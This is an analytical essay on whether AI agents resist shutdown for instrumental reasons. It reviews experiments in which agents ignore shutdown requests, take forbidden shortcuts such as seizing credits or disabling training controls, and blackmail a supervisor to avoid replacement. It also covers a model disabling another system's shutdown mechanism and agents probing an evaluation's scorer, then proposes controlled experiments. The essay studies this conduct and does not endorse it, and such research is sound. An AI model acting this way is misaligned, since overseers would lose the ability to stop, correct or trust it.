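Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned shutdown requests and nearly all the hidden ones, but it always stopped on these tasks when it could verify the request. This looks like caution about unverified text rather than a wish to keep running. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped regardless of who asked. A shutdown test that offers no way to verify the request therefore measures a model's trust in the request as well as its resistance to shutdown.

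### Reasoning from the assigned task

Some agents checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. This happened in about 0.5% of all trials, based on the reported percentages. In one such trial, Kimi K3 asked to postpone a scheduled shutdown because it had finished a fix but hadn't submitted it.

Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons agents gave. In between a quarter and a third of the non-compliant responses, depending on the dataset, agents said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Agents complied most often when told that someone had cancelled the task, as one would expect if they otherwise carried on in order to finish it. But without the signature check, they complied most often with a request from a human overseer. Many agents gave no reason, including 52% of the non-compliant ones on SWE-bench.

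Stated reasons can be misleading, so it is better to change how useful the behaviour is and see whether it becomes less common. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, did this with seven simulated office tasks. Each has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud-computing credits from another team or disabling the controls that would end a training run. Ten models attempted eight versions of each task three times, which gave 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The reported differences between versions give these rates, each based on 210 runs:

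| Version of the task | Took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure doesn't work | 17.6% |

The drop from 8.1% to 0.5% is good evidence that agents respond to whether the shortcut is useful, because it was permitted in both versions. Habit or imitation alone would probably have produced the useless shortcut more often. The researchers reviewed the 86 cases and found that the agent used the shortcut to pursue the task in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

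However, the models didn't always take a shortcut when it was useful. When the official procedure in the cloud-credit task couldn't cover a shortfall, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the task unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. All ten models faced the same tasks, and the shortcuts could serve the same number of goals for each, so a count of goals can't explain why the models differed.

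Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues write that such behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. They found that an agent may break a rule when this helps with its immediate task, but they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

### Rewarded habits and imitated text

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) compared publicly released copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think from several stages of its training to separate the effects of different kinds of training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts that He and colleagues created in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The prompts cover shutdown, self-copying, hacking and several kinds of deception. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the behaviour in question.

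| Stage of training | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The model gave such answers a quarter of the time before any reinforcement learning, so imitating text was enough to produce them. Some prompts also encourage them, such as a request to describe how an AI system would deal with climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that people might not notice.

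Reinforcement learning first raised the rate and then lowered it. A larger model from the same family also ended lower than it started, going from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested it only at the start and end of training. The set of possible reward functions didn't change during training, so a count over that set can't explain the rise and fall. But this is weak evidence against the theorems themselves, because correct answers to maths and coding problems seldom require power.

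The measurements are also imprecise. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also limited answer length. If the model's reasoning got longer later in training, the limit may have cut off plans that the judges would have counted.

Imitation explains some of the most striking cases better than task reasoning does. In an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quoted a later version in which most models still resorted to blackmail, although they had no explicit goal and the replacement system had the same aims. Some of the models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers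 thought the likely cause was a mixture of a desire to survive, poor reasoning and suspicion about the scenario. The emails also set up a familiar plot, and a model that has learned from fiction may continue it.

A model may even protect another model. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled another system's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had previously worked well together. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing any task. Protecting another system doesn't obviously help a model with its own work, so this looks more like loyalty learned from human writing, unless the model expected the other system to be useful later.

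Tests that models take during training can also teach them what to pursue. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answer keys, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Understanding the scorer would help an agent pass, and training may often have rewarded passing. The finding is consistent both with agents reasoning about how to complete the task and with agents repeating a habit that training rewarded. Neither explanation depends on what agents with other goals would do.

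### Counting tasks instead of learned goals

Commenters on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post disagreed about whether task reasoning supports the larger argument. One distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, where an agent avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself that training instils. He thought narrow convergence fully explained the behaviour in the maths test, and that developers could manage it by telling an agent which instructions take priority.

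Another participant replied that an agent doesn't need a lasting goal, because it could work out in each new session that staying switched on helps with whatever it has to do. Even if each session gave the agent a different utility function, almost all of those functions would lead it to the same intermediate goals.

This is probably the best way to connect the theorems to current language models. Users assign a wide variety of tasks, so a forecaster can sample those tasks instead of guessing at a distribution over hidden goals. Instructions also redirect an agent from one outcome to another, much as a changed parameter does in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem.

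*ShutdownMod* comes close to testing this idea. Stopping early prevents an agent from finishing almost any unfinished task, so agents that cared only about their tasks would nearly always have carried on. The tested agents carried on in about 2% of trials. Evidently, users' instructions determine what these agents work on, but the task is not their only objective. They also give weight to a request to stop, usually more than they give to the task.

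The second participant expected this to change as developers train agents on longer projects, which reward instrumental reasoning more. He also doubted that instructions against one unwanted behaviour would prevent others. The existing tests can't settle this. Biyani and colleagues point out that the tests cover only goals the agent receives in its instructions, and that agents that acquired bad goals in training might resist more. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would also get a perfect score.

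### Why one case can't confirm a proportion

The theorems are about proportions, so to test them we need to know how many agents resisted and how many didn't, since one agent that resists shows only that resistance is possible.

Suppose researchers try 60 independent combinations of model and scenario. If 5% of all possible combinations produce resistance, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If 75% do, they are practically certain to find one. So a report of at least one case hardly helps us choose between the two figures. Resistance in a single combination picked at random would be more informative, because it is 15 times as likely under the higher figure.

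We can learn a lot about Gemini 2.5 Pro from a thousand attempts, but they all come from one training process. *ShutdownMod* similarly covers only seven trained models in its 63,000 trials. Even if all seven had always complied, we couldn't rule out a high rate of resistance among models in general. If 35% of models resisted, a sample of seven independently trained models would include no resisters almost 5% of the time. Real models also aren't independent, since their developers use similar methods and overlapping text.

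A proportion that matched the theorem wouldn't show that the count explains the behaviour. If three quarters of agents avoided shutdown where the theorem gives three quarters, those agents might all have copied the behaviour from the same stories. Researchers would have to change the count and see whether the behaviour changed with it.

### An experiment with many trained agents

Researchers could begin with a simulated lobby like the one in the warehouse example. An agent can shut down or enter one of three rooms, and it keeps receiving the reward of whichever state it chooses. The researchers would draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, train a small network on them by gradient steps, and record its final choice. They would do this for 400 networks, each with new rewards and a new random starting point. Optimal agents would avoid shutdown 75% of the time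 on average, and in a sample of 400 the share would usually fall between 71% and 79%.

Gradient training would probably come close to that figure, because the agents practise the choice many times, as in the two-action example. The outcome is less clear if the researchers train the agents only in the warehouse and then put them in the lobby for the first time. For a new choice with three rooms, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* implies that at least 75% of compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. The experiment would show whether networks that have learned only about shelves behave as if training had drawn one of those goals at random.

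A match could still be misleading, because an agent with no objective that walks through one of four doors at random also avoids shutdown 75% of the time. To detect this, the researchers could add two more doors that lead to the same shutdown state. Half of the six doors would then lead to shutdown, so an agent picking at random would avoid it only 50% of the time. Agents that choose between final states would still avoid it 75% of the time, because the extra doors lead to no new final states.

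Changing the number of rooms would directly test whether the number of alternatives matters. The predicted share is 50% with one room, 90% with nine, and 99% with 99. If the observed share rose in the same way, the number of alternatives would be a good explanation. If it stayed at 80% throughout, something else would be responsible, perhaps a visual feature of the shutdown door that networks tend to avoid.

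The distribution of rewards also matters. If shutdown gives zero reward and every other state gives a negative one, agents should choose shutdown however many rooms there are. The researchers could also ask engineers to write rewards for a useful robot, then compare the share of agents that avoid shutdown under those rewards with the share under random ones.

Experiments with larger networks and longer training would test Turner and Tadepalli's suspicion that more capable learning methods are easier to redirect. If they are right, weak agents should often miss the best room, and stronger ones should come closer to the predicted share. The researchers should also compare architectures. If two kinds of network had the same training but behaved differently in the new lobby, the difference would have to come from inductive bias, since the count is the same for both.

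Some existing work supplies parts of this experiment. Mingard and colleagues' million training runs show that large samples are feasible for small networks, though theirs were classifiers. Turner and colleagues note that staying alive in Atari games helps an agent finish the game and also satisfy a reward for curiosity. This example shows the same behaviour under only two rewards, and testing a proportion would require hundreds of rewards.

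Language models are too expensive to train from scratch 400 times, but researchers could fine-tune a small one repeatedly with different rewards and random seeds. They could also test the rival explanations one at a time. Pretraining a model without stories and essays about AI systems that resist shutdown would show how much of the resistance comes from imitation. Interrupting half of the agents during training and rewarding them for stopping would show how much comes from habit. Making further work useless, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with their shortcuts, would show how much comes from reasoning about the task. If removing the stories and essays eliminated resistance while the rewards and the number of alternatives stayed the same, the number of alternatives would not have been the cause.
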